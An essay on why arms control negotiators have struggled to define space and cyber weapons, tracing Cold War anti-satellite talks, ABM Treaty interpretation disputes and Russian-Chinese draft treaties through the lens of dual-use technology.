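# The problem of defining space weapons and cyber weapons in arms control, and its parallel in AI

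## Why a weapons treaty needs a definition, and what dual use does to it

Arms control is the practice of states agreeing to limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. The best-known treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most of them restrict a named class of object. States have tried to extend arms control to outer space since the late 1950s and to computer networks since the late 1990s, but they have never agreed on what a "space weapon" or a "cyber weapon" is. In both fields, most of the equipment that could do harm also has ordinary uses. A satellite that can approach another satellite to refuel it can also ram it, and software that a company uses to probe its own defences can also be used to probe someone else's. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since run into a similar problem.

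### What a definition does

A treaty's definition determines which objects the parties give up and which they may keep. Governments use it to decide which stocks and factories to declare, inspectors use it to decide what to look for, and everyone relies on it when one party accuses another of a breach. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2023), a glossary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Secure World Foundation, divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the data, and judging whether a party has complied. Without a definition, monitors do not know what data to collect, and those judging compliance have no standard to apply.

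The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, so it already covers toxic compounds that nobody has yet invented. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work with biological agents for peaceful and protective purposes and forbids it for hostile ones, but defines neither "peaceful" nor "hostile". West and Doucet (2022) examined 56 arms control agreements for lessons that might apply in orbit. In *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, they conclude that the lack of definitions makes the biological treaty almost impossible to verify. That treaty also has no inspectorate, so the vague wording is not the only obstacle to verification.

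A treaty's definition can be over-inclusive, covering objects the parties never meant to limit, or under-inclusive, leaving out objects that do the same harm as the banned ones. West and Doucet expect a blanket ban on weapons in space to fail through over-inclusion, because it would cover so many ordinary satellites that it would soon mean nothing. Their example of under-inclusion is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the number and tonnage of the most important warships but did not limit some other classes, and the naval arms race carried on in a different direction. Drafters who widen the wording to close such a gap usually cover more harmless equipment too, and this problem is worst where harmless and harmful objects share the same features.

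### Five kinds of definition and one satellite

On 21 July 2026 a rocket launched the Mission Robotic Vehicle from Cape Canaveral. According to *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites lifts off* (2026), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the craft will take about a year to reach geosynchronous orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, where hundreds of commercial, government and military satellites operate. It has two robotic arms with seven joints each and interchangeable tools. Its owner, the Northrop Grumman subsidiary SpaceLogistics, will use them to inspect, upgrade and relocate satellites and to attach small propulsion units that add six or more years to a satellite's life. Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman* (2026) adds debris removal to the planned work. Within a week of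 the launch, Udinmwen's *US launches robotic satellite mechanic with dual-use technology* (2026) described the arms as a possible future anti-satellite weapon, a system for destroying, damaging or disabling satellites. Whether the vehicle counts as a weapon depends on the kind of definition a treaty uses.

The simplest kind of definition is a list of the systems negotiators want to limit. An inspector only has to match an object to an entry. Lists suit mature weapons with few variants, such as the classes of nuclear missile that the United States and the Soviet Union limited during the Cold War. But they tend to leave out things they should cover, and they go out of date because engineers can build something new that does the same job. A list of today's recognised anti-satellite systems would begin with missiles fired from the ground and would not include the Mission Robotic Vehicle. Adding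 an entry for "satellites with robotic arms" would cover the vehicle, but it would also ban the whole satellite repair trade.

A parameter threshold defines a weapon by a measurable quantity instead of by name. West and Doucet mention lasers above a certain power as a candidate for space. Measurement leaves less to argue about, but somebody has to find a number that separates the harmful from the harmless, and builders can stop just short of it. For the servicing vehicle, the threshold could be the strength of its arms, the fuel on board or the precision of its approach, but none of these works well, because a craft that can take hold of a customer's satellite and move it can do the same to an adversary's. DARPA set out to service satellites that have no purpose-built fittings for a repair craft, and a satellite that a rival might want to disable would usually have none either.

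Under a purpose-based definition, an object is a weapon if someone designed, modified or intended it to do harm. The repair vehicle is therefore not a weapon, because it was designed to mend things. Such definitions place little burden on industry, and Russia and China chose one for their draft treaty on weapons in space, the PPWT. But they miss weapons when an owner can quickly and secretly convert a harmless design to another use. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its own malfunctioning satellites with an interceptor built to stop ballistic missiles. Silverstein, Porras and Borrie (2020) note in *Alternative Approaches and Indicators for the Prevention of an Arms Race* that the conversion required only a software change. The word "modified" might cover this case, but a foreign inspector would have had little chance of detecting the change.

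An effects-based definition classifies an object by the harm it can do, regardless of its builder's intent. If a weapon is anything that *can* damage a satellite, servicing vehicles are weapons, and so are many other spacecraft. Regina Hagen and Jürgen Scheffran, in Vignard, Hadfield and colleagues' *Making Space for Security?* (2003), pointed out that any manoeuvrable spacecraft could push a satellite off its orbit, bump into it or release explosives beside it. West and Doucet think that such claims exaggerate the danger. To intercept another object in orbit, a satellite needs a sensor that measures the target's relative position, software that turns the measurements into course corrections, and much finer control of its thrusters and orientation than a standard satellite has. Most communications and observation satellites do not need these capabilities. This is a good argument, and it reduces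 the number of craft the definition wrongly covers to a few, but servicing vehicles are still among them.

Drafters can avoid that result by banning only harm that actually occurs. The Environmental Modification Convention, for example, bans hostile manipulation of the environment that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Under such a rule, the vehicle stays lawful until it damages something, and the wording may not cover even that damage. A ban on causing long-lived debris would not cover an arm that bent an antenna and left no fragments.

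Under a use-based definition, the vehicle would become a weapon when its operator seized a satellite without the owner's consent. This is the most accurate of the five definitions for this machine, because it permits paid repairs but still covers the attack. However, a government could build a dozen such vehicles and station them near a rival's missile-warning satellites without breaking the rule, and the first breach would come at the same time as the damage. Parties can also disagree about what they have seen. In workshops held by West and Doucet, participants recalled that during the drafting of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each claimed that many of the other's naval activities were threatening or hostile.

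Working treaties combine these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals by their effects, exempts them when the purpose is peaceful, and lists particular compounds in schedules for closer control. A space treaty could do the same, but it would still have to deal with objects whose peaceful and hostile versions are physically identical.

### Dual use and dual purpose

The usual name for that trouble is "dual use", a term whose meaning varies by field. Azcárate Ortega (2023), in *Not a Rose by Any Other Name*, describes several senses. Export control officials apply it to any item with military potential, even if hypothetical. Nuclear specialists may use it for an asset that has both nuclear and non-nuclear roles. Lawyers who decide what an army may attack have no such category. For them, an object either is a military objective or is not, and one test is its current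 use. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, uses the term for technology meant for beneficial purposes that people can misuse for harmful ones. This sense distinguishes good uses from bad ones, and either kind can be military or civilian.

Azcárate Ortega (2022), speaking for UNIDIR at a United Nations working group on space threats, proposed distinguishing dual-use space objects from dual-purpose ones. Dual-use objects serve military and civilian users, either at the same time or alternately. Navigation satellites are the standard example, since the same signal guides delivery vans and bombs. Dual-purpose objects have a benign function, such as repairing satellites or clearing debris, but an operator could use them against other spacecraft. She borrowed the terms from the law of targeting, in which "use" refers to an object's present function and "purpose" to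 its intended future one.

The two categories worry governments for opposite reasons. Governments fear that an enemy will attack a navigation or communications satellite because it helps an army, and that civilians will lose the service. They fear that a robotic arm or a debris harpoon will itself be used as a weapon. A rule written for one category can therefore be useless or harmful when applied to the other. Limits on military services would do nothing about a hostile robotic arm, while limits on close manoeuvring could stop a repair craft from rescuing a satellite on which both hospitals and armies depend.

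The Mission Robotic Vehicle is dual-purpose by design, but its history makes it harder to classify. Azcárate Ortega describes dual-purpose craft as generally civilian or commercial in operation and developed without a military objective. A private company owns this vehicle, but DARPA led the development of the robotics with the Naval Research Laboratory. DARPA intends to transfer the programme to the US Space Force, which would coordinate the vehicle's commercial work with its own servicing plans. A foreign observer could reasonably classify the craft as both dual-purpose and dual-use. Azcárate Ortega and Samson allow for such overlap, and they note that not everyone accepts the distinction and that neither phrase is a term of art in international law.

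Some delegations call dual-purpose craft "capability neutral", meaning that the craft itself endangers nobody and the real difficulty is judging the operator's intent. If that is right, a rule should restrict conduct, such as approaching a satellite without its owner's consent, rather than rely on lists and thresholds. Defence planners can fairly reply that they must prepare for what a rival's equipment could do in a crisis some years from now, and that intentions can change much faster than hardware.

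### Words, recognition and will

Debates about space and cyber weapons often conflate three difficulties: agreeing on definitions, telling lawful objects from banned ones in practice, and getting states to want a limit at all. Progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

Governments and experts disagree about what counts as a space weapon. Some hold that it must be located in space. Others include ground-based missiles that can reach a satellite, and some also count weapons that strike ground stations or the radio links between ground and orbit. Azcárate Ortega and Samson add that some languages have no word for "weaponization", so their speakers use "militarization" both for placing weapons in orbit and for any military activity, including weather forecasting for an army. Negotiators can still adopt a working definition for a single treaty without settling the general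 concept.

Even if every state agreed that a space weapon is a satellite built to damage other satellites, they would struggle to recognise one. A repair craft and an attack craft with the same robotic arms would look alike through a telescope and on the launch pad. Hagen and Scheffran accepted that nobody could verify the absence of manoeuvrable craft with hostile potential. They suggested that operators announce their manoeuvres and meetings in orbit beforehand, so that observers would need to follow up only the departures from plan. In computing, Lin finds the same problem in the payload, the part of a hostile program that acts once it is inside a system. Only the payload determines whether an intrusion is spying or sabotage, and a victim who discovers the intrusion usually cannot be certain which it is.

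Negotiators have sometimes dealt with dual use through rules on design. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required the parties to maintain design differences that the other side could observe. Whether this approach works depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions of a technology, which scholars call distinguishability, and on how widely the technology has spread through armed forces and the economy, which they call integration.

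Better drafting or engineering will not help if governments do not want a limit. Lin observes that states have not agreed that using cyber weapons is harmful in itself, or even that they should avoid acquiring them; each considers its own espionage useful but sees other states' espionage as harmful. Silverstein and colleagues recount that in the United Nations debate on space, Western governments long maintained that existing law was adequate and doubted that a further treaty was necessary. A better definition of "space weapon" would not give them a reason to change that view.

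West and Doucet asked their workshop participants, specialists in arms control and space, to rate how far each obstacle to arms control in orbit could be overcome. Participants gave definitions and verification 3.8 out of 5 each, and dual-use capability 3.4. They rated lack of political will the hardest to overcome, at 2.5.

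## 1967 to 1994, from the Outer Space Treaty to the failed Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and American intelligence officials thought they could recognise such weapons if Moscow put them there. Both governments had seen radiation from American high-altitude nuclear tests in 1962 disable at least six satellites, including British and Soviet ones, as Su recounts in *Space Arms Control* (2015). The two powers agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in space, then announced that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made that announcement binding.

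### Article IV and what it left out

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans parties from putting into orbit around the Earth any object carrying nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", installing such weapons on the Moon or another celestial body, or stationing them in space by other means. Its second paragraph bans military bases, military manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon on celestial bodies, but not in orbit around the Earth. The treaty does not define "weapon" or "weapons of mass destruction".

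For the meaning of "weapons of mass destruction", negotiators could draw on a 1948 description by a United Nations commission. It covered atomic weapons, weapons using radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quotes that passage alongside testimony by Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, who told senators that the phrase covered any weapon that could lead to the same type of catastrophe as a nuclear one. The working definition was therefore a short list plus an effects test, and the test required far more harm than any weather or communications satellite could cause. Some cases remained doubtful. Su mentions a dispute over whether a nuclear device for deflecting an asteroid would count as a weapon, which depends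 on whether the word refers to what the device can do or to what its owner means to do with it.

The Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit each other's stations on the Moon, but it has no provision for inspecting anything in orbit. American officials judged that they could rely on their own intelligence. In 1966 US analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. Satellites were still few, and military ones differed from civilian ones in their physical features, development and deployment.

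Article IV does not cover most of the weapons that later negotiators argued about. It permits satellites armed with conventional explosives, as well as missiles that climb from the ground to their target without entering orbit, even if they carry nuclear warheads. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles of this kind on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1964 to 1970.

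Scholars disagree about whether the drafters left out conventional weapons on purpose. Su reports one view that nobody foresaw such weapons and another that the United States wanted to preserve its freedom in space. The first view is hard to sustain, because the Pentagon had already approved Satellite Inspector in 1960, an Air Force project for a craft that would manoeuvre close to a Soviet satellite and destroy it. The United States also had reason to be wary of broad wording, because a treaty that kept everything military out of orbit would have outlawed spy satellites. Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes a 1950 report in which the research institute RAND stressed the need for better intelligence about the Soviet Union and for a favourable context in which to use such satellites. Governments used the phrase "peaceful purposes". According to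 UNIDIR's *Outer Space and Global Security* (2003), nobody ever clearly defined it, but most people understood it to allow military satellites and to exclude weapons.

The verb "place" in Article IV also caused trouble. The Soviet Union had developed a missile that would enter orbit, travel the long way round the Earth and come down on its target before completing a circuit. Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but does not forbid building the means to do it. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms, which the US Senate never approved, closed that gap by banning the development, testing and deployment of "systems for placing" such weapons in orbit, expressly including these partial-orbit missiles.

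Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty also regulates the effects of space activities. It requires parties to act with "due regard" to other states' interests and to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference. Su argues that the drafters never meant this wording to outlaw anti-satellite tests. When states were negotiating an earlier United Nations declaration, the Soviet Union proposed requiring prior consent from countries that an activity might harm, and Britain responded with the milder "due regard". Governments have been reluctant to invoke the article even after tests that created large amounts of debris. Su suspects that spacefaring states do not want to bind themselves in case they need to run similar tests.

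### Banning acts instead of weapons, 1977 to 1979

The Soviet Union tested an interceptor against satellites between 1968 and 1971 and began a new series of tests in 1976. Advisers to President Gerald Ford judged that nobody could enforce or verify a rule keeping weapons out of space. Ford approved a new American anti-satellite programme in his last 48 hours in office, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. His successor, Jimmy Carter, proposed talks to Moscow in March 1977, and the Pentagon announced the same month that it was speeding up its military space programmes.

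American officials struggled with definitions before they met the Soviet delegation. Slocombe told the defence secretary in *Information Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* that senior officials still had to review the definition of "interference with space objects", the act they intended to ban. Carter's advisers then agreed on a framework, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. It would prohibit testing anti-satellite systems in space or against objects in space, but permit testing electronic warfare systems, such as jammers, in space and against space objects. Carter drew arrows to the two sentences stating these rules and wrote "seems in conflict" in the margin. The advisers also wanted to ban electronic interference with satellites in peacetime but allow it in war, so a country could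 have lawfully owned and tested a jammer but not used it against satellites until fighting began.

The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979. By the third round they were drafting a list of forbidden acts. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State*, Buchheim reported on a restricted meeting of 4 May 1979, where he led the American side. He wanted both governments to promise not to damage, destroy or change the trajectory of each other's space objects. Oleg Khlestov, the Soviet negotiator, wanted an exhaustive list of actions that impeded a satellite's normal functioning. Such a list suits governments that cannot agree on what a weapon is, because it forbids the same acts whether the attacker uses a missile, a laser or a robotic arm.

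The two sides could not agree on what to do about a satellite that itself did harm. Khlestov wanted an exception for "hostile acts", which would let a state use the forbidden measures against an object engaged in "pernicious" activity. He argued that the list of forbidden measures included every effective way to counter a satellite, so a state would have no good defence without the exception. It might have minutes or hours to respond, while withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that there were other ways to frustrate a satellite's mission, though he declined to name them, and that the parties could consult, amend the agreement or withdraw. He found it hard to take seriously the idea that a hypothetical danger might suddenly become "a monster which could devour the whole city of Cleveland". His colleague General Bradburn argued that an agreement with the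 exception would limit nothing, since each side could take whatever defensive measures it wished.

The U.S. government considered this perhaps the hardest issue left. On 17 May the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the Soviet ambassador that the exception "would make the agreement hollow", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Vance offered to reaffirm the United Nations Charter's right of self-defence and to arrange prompt consultations.

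Soviet officials' idea of a harmful satellite went beyond armed ones. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (March 1979) gave direct broadcast satellites, which send television straight to viewers' dishes, as an example of what the Soviet side might treat as "illegal". Soviet officials also worried that the United States might claim protection for a nominally American satellite that China was using. Vance suggested covering any satellite that either party had launched, as long as that party still shared in its use. By May the two sides were close to agreement on which objects to protect, but they still disagreed about conduct. The negotiators had avoided defining a weapon by listing acts instead, but the Soviet exception would have required them to say which uses of a satellite were hostile enough for it to lose its protection, a decision the Soviet text left to the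 government that wanted to attack the satellite.

### The Space Shuttle

During the talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, on the list of banned anti-satellite systems. The Shuttle had not yet flown, but a newspaper report on the Helsinki talks predicted that it could seize satellites intact for American experts to examine in space and then return to orbit. The CIA's *Responses to Questions Regarding ASAT From Senator Warner* contains the charge that the Shuttle's tasks included "inspection" of Soviet spacecraft and even the capture of satellites.

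The American delegation refused, saying the Shuttle would not serve as an anti-satellite system in any respect. Moscow was classifying the Shuttle by its capabilities, while Washington was classifying it by its intended use. In Azcárate Ortega's later terms, the Shuttle was both dual-purpose and dual-use, since the Pentagon also intended to fly military payloads on it. American officials struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify their assurance.

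Some Soviet specialists feared that the Shuttle could be used for a nuclear attack as well as to capture satellites. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* describes a March 1976 study by Yu. G. Sikharulidze and Dmitry Okhotsimsky of the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. They concluded that a Shuttle launched from California could dive out of its orbit as it passed over Moscow and release a nuclear weapon. Day calls the idea a myth, but it may help explain why American statements of peaceful intent did not reassure Soviet officials.

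The Americans similarly feared that Moscow could hide anti-satellite equipment on its satellites. Senior US officials had recognised in 1978 that verifying a ban "would be extremely difficult", because so many space systems built for other purposes could also serve as weapons. The confidence of 1966 had faded as both countries began, during the 1970s, to operate space stations and spacecraft that could meet and dock with other objects.

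Historians give different weight to these disputes as reasons the talks ended. The U.S. State Department's *Preface* to its published records of the talks lists technical definitions of anti-satellite capabilities and Moscow's insistence on including the Shuttle as obstacles. Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, also find basic disagreements over which satellites to protect and which systems to ban. But they attribute the suspension to the wait for the Senate to ratify SALT II, and then to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their account, Washington also wanted Soviet concessions without offering anything of equal value. The Soviet Union had an interceptor it had tested many times and the United States had no current equivalent, so Moscow would have given up more under a ban.

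Disputes over scope had already delayed the agreement before the invasion removed the chance to settle them. The delegations closed the third round in June 1979, six months before the invasion, because, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, they had gone as far as they could without further study at home. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II that same month, so relations had not yet broken down.

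### The Soviet drafts of 1981 and 1983

The space shuttle *Columbia* first flew in April 1981. Later that week Brezhnev called for a cosmic ocean "free of weapons of any kind", and a newspaper report headed *Shuttle worries Russia* described the speech as aimed at the shuttle. In August the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the United Nations a draft treaty. In a National Security Council memorandum, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that *Columbia*'s performance may have been the immediate reason for the proposal.

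The 1981 draft would have banned states from placing objects carrying weapons of any kind in orbit, installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The ban explicitly covered reusable manned vehicles, existing or future. Moscow had sought stricter treatment of the Shuttle in the earlier talks. Under the draft, the Shuttle would have been lawful as long as it carried no weapons, but the draft did not define "weapons" and other governments could not look inside the cargo bay.

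The draft had two other weaknesses from an American point of view. It dealt with weapons stationed in space, while the Soviet interceptor stayed on the ground until it was launched against a target. It also protected satellites from destruction, damage and interference only if their owners had put them in orbit in strict accordance with the ban. A government that believed a satellite carried a weapon could therefore argue that the satellite was unprotected, much as it could have under the "hostile acts" exception of 1979.

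In August 1983 Gromyko submitted a broader draft treaty, which would have banned the use of force in space and from space against the Earth. Parties would not test or deploy space-based weapons for destroying objects on Earth, in the atmosphere or in space. They would not damage other states' satellites, disrupt their functioning or change their trajectories. They would also create no new anti-satellite systems and destroy those they already had, which addressed the complaint about the Soviet interceptor. The draft also barred states from testing or using manned spacecraft for military purposes, including anti-satellite ones, which would have ended all of the Shuttle's work for the Pentagon.

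The 1983 draft banned both acts and equipment, but it named the equipment without defining it. To apply the draft, the parties would have had to decide whether an "anti-satellite system" meant one built to attack satellites or any system that could attack them. The Soviet interceptor clearly qualified, but the draft gave no way to decide whether a manoeuvrable spacecraft or a missile defence interceptor did.

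The Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) argued for starting with a moratorium on anti-satellite tests while neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could yet threaten the other's vital satellites. It warned that more advanced weapons would be harder to verify, which might make a limit impossible. A moratorium did not require either side to determine the purpose of every spacecraft, and the United States had been detecting Soviet interceptor tests since 1968. But it would not have covered equipment never tested as a weapon, including spacecraft whose crews practiced meeting other objects in orbit during peaceful missions.

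### The Reagan administration's case against a ban

Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, turned down the Soviet proposals because they would be difficult to verify. In a March 1984 report to Congress, the administration argued that anti-satellite capabilities "are inherent in some systems developed for other missions", and that nobody could therefore verify compliance with a comprehensive ban. It worried, for example, that the Soviet Union could destroy American spacecraft under the guise of peaceful docking operations. The CIA had concluded in 1982 that the planned Mir space station would give Soviet researchers cover for work on anti-satellite and other military missions.

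Inspecting a satellite closely might in principle show whether it concealed a weapon, but it could also reveal how the satellite worked. By the 1980s American forces were using satellites for surveillance and for directing precise strikes, and companies were using them in shipping and other industries. The administration concluded in the report that disclosing how these satellites worked could "create an unacceptable risk". A ban would therefore be impossible to verify without inspections that exposed the equipment it was meant to protect.

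The Reagan administration had other reasons to oppose a ban. It was developing an anti-satellite missile for launch from F-15 fighters, and in 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. But the verification argument was probably not just a pretext, because Carter's officials had privately reached much the same judgement while trying to negotiate a ban. The argument was strongest against the comprehensive ban that the report addressed and weaker against limits on tests, which foreign sensors could often observe.

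### "Other physical principles"

SDI also raised a question about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which was still in force. The treaty restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to a few fixed, land-based sites for missile defence. Article V barred them from developing, testing or deploying "ABM systems or components" based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars.

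The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. In a side text, Agreed Statement D, the parties agreed to discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars.

For more than a decade, the usual reading was that Article V banned the development and testing of space-based lasers for missile defence. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a different reading. Its lawyers, led by the State Department's legal adviser Abraham Sofaer, argued that the words "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the three components of 1972. On their reading, Article V did not cover lasers. Only Agreed Statement D did, and it restricted deployment but not development or testing. They also argued that the negotiators would not have needed the statement if Article V had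 already covered lasers.

Defenders of the older reading replied that Article II defined a system by its function, and that the list after "currently" gave examples of what performed that function in 1972. They argued that Agreed Statement D was still needed under their reading, because the treaty allowed development and testing of fixed, land-based systems. Without the statement, a party could have deployed new kinds of defence at its permitted site without further agreement. The older reading fits the structure of the treaty better, because the broad reading would permit tests in orbit of a laser that did exactly what Article II describes. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn in 1987 after reviewing the classified negotiating record. The Reagan administration continued to call the broad reading legally correct but said it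 would keep SDI within the older one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

The word "component" was open to dispute even under the older reading. The Pentagon planned to track warheads with an infrared sensor carried on an aircraft, but Article V forbade air-based components. Officials called the sensor an "adjunct" and maintained that it could assist a radar but not replace one. That claim depended on the sensor's performance, and the treaty set no measure of performance for such sensors.

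The same difficulty affected anti-satellite weapons. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that directed-energy weapons such as lasers could be used against either satellites or ballistic missiles. *ASAT Arms Control* says that the treaty covered any anti-satellite weapon capable of countering strategic missiles, including one based on other physical principles, but did not make clear how to infer that capability. A government could therefore develop missile defence technology under the name of an anti-satellite programme, as long as the weapon stayed below this undefined threshold of capability.

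### Lists and performance thresholds

The ABM Treaty contained one numerical threshold. The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, outside permitted locations if the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. But they exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for verifying arms control agreements. This exception depended on a radar's purpose, and it soon caused a dispute.

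In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The US government said it was for early warning of missile attack, and the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward. A radar for either job could be enormous, so the antenna's size did not show its purpose, but its location and the direction it faced supported the American view. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The threshold had not identified the radar's purpose, but together with the siting rules it had given the United States something visible to challenge.

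Soviet negotiators tried a similar approach to weapons in space in 1987. At the Reykjavik summit the previous October, Mikhail Gorbachev had asked Reagan to confine work on space-based defences to laboratories, and the two had parted without an agreement. Moscow now suggested that the parties draw up a list of devices, such as lasers, mirrors and interceptors, and ban from space any that exceeded agreed performance limits. This would have replaced the argument over "components" with measurable properties, and a state could have carried out research below the limits whatever its purpose.

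Physics makes such limits harder to set than they sound. The intensity of a laser beam on a distant target increases roughly with the power of the laser and with the square of the mirror's diameter:

I ∝ P D² / (λ² R²)

Here P is the power, D the diameter of the mirror, λ the wavelength and R the distance. A builder who halves the power and widens the mirror by about 41 per cent gets the same intensity, so a limit on power alone is easy to evade. A limit on mirror diameter would also restrict telescopes. The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, has a mirror 2.4 metres wide. A mirror of that size could in principle focus a 2.7-micrometre infrared laser to a spot about a metre across at 1,000 kilometres. A two-metre limit would have banned Hubble, while a three-metre limit would have allowed optics good enough for a weapon. Negotiators could have combined power, diameter and wavelength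 in one figure, but inspectors would then have had to measure all three.

The Reagan administration refused to bargain over the numbers, so these problems did not decide the outcome. Paul Nitze, the president's senior adviser on arms control, wanted to discuss with Moscow what the ABM Treaty allowed. Weinberger and others opposed any talks that might put new limits on SDI, and Reagan sided with them. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments postponed the dispute by agreeing to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972", wording that each could interpret in its own way.

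Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1980s also failed over verification. American officials said a ban would require on-site inspection and international observer teams, but they would not accept the security risks of giving inspectors access to their own space systems. In the same period, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces and START I in 1991. American officials therefore objected to what inspectors might learn from satellites and spacecraft.

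The two sides did eventually negotiate numerical limits for interceptors, but the purpose was to distinguish defences against intercontinental missiles from defences against shorter-range ones. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that the ABM Treaty should apply only to systems tested against targets moving faster than five kilometres per second. Warheads of intercontinental missiles exceed that speed, while those of shorter-range missiles do not. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors. A text signed in 1997 allowed systems whose interceptors flew no faster than three kilometres per second, provided that their test targets stayed below five. The text never entered into force, and it did not protect satellites.

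### The Geneva committee, 1985 to 1994

In the early 1980s the United Nations General Assembly asked its disarmament negotiating body in Geneva to take up the prevention of an arms race in outer space. The body, by then called the Conference on Disarmament, set up a committee on the subject in 1985 and renewed it each year until 1994. The committee had a mandate to examine and identify issues but not to negotiate a treaty, so delegations proposed definitions without having to reconcile them in a common text.

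China proposed defining space weapons by their purpose. A device based anywhere would count if it was designed to attack or damage spacecraft, disrupt their normal functioning or change their orbits. A device based in space would also count if it was designed to do similar harm to objects on land, at sea or in the air. This wording covered ground-based missiles and could cover jammers, which disrupt a satellite's functioning without damaging it. The definition would have excluded the Shuttle, since NASA had not designed it to attack satellites. It might also have excluded a weapon that a government hid inside a peaceful design.

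In 1988 Venezuela proposed amending Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty to ban "space strike weapons". It defined these by capability, as any offensive or defensive device, whatever its scientific principle, that could destroy or damage an object in space from anywhere, or an object anywhere from space. The reference to scientific principles would have prevented another dispute like the one over lasers and the ABM Treaty. The definition also included the operational components of such devices and any system able to intercept ballistic missiles in flight, so the ban would have covered much of missile defence. Read literally, it covered the Shuttle and many manoeuvrable spacecraft, but it might not have covered a jammer that left its target undamaged.

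The Soviet Union also spoke of "space strike weapons", which included both weapons in orbit and ground-based anti-satellite systems. Its wording emphasised destruction and SDI. In 1987, East Germany and Mongolia proposed a narrower approach, a treaty that would ban anti-satellite weapons and guarantee the immunity of space objects. A proposal limited to satellites could leave most of missile defence to other talks, but negotiators would still have to decide how to treat interceptors that could hit both missiles and satellites.

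The differences between these texts were partly technical and partly political. Delegations disagreed over whether to judge a device by its design or its capabilities, and each chose a scope that suited its view of SDI. The United States had the most to lose from a broad definition, and it held to the Western position that no further treaty was needed. Since the Conference decides by consensus, the committee could not move from comparing definitions to drafting a treaty.

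The Conference did not re-establish the committee after 1994. UNIDIR attributes the deadlock that began in 1995 to American opposition. China's purpose-based approach later reappeared in the PPWT, the draft treaty it proposed with Russia.

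## 2001 to 2015, the Russian and Chinese draft treaty and its definition of a space weapon

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, ending the treaty's ban on space-based missile defences. Two weeks later Russia and China gave the Conference on Disarmament a working paper outlining a new treaty, with Belarus, Indonesia, Syria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe as co-sponsors. In a speech reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Russia-China CD Working Paper on New Space Treaty, June 27* (2002), the Russian ambassador, Leonid Skotnikov, linked the two events and complained that no law now stopped a state from putting conventional weapons, including anti-satellite weapons, into orbit.

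The paper proposed that states should not place weapons of any kind in space, threaten or use force against space objects, or help anyone else to do so. Its ban on placing weapons closely followed the Soviet draft of 1981, which also did not define "weapon". Skotnikov spoke of "strike weapons" and assured delegates that satellites that provide armies with communications and navigation would remain lawful. The paper also required each party to publish its space programme, declare its launch sites and the parameters of the objects it launched, and notify others of launches. Later drafts made these disclosures voluntary.

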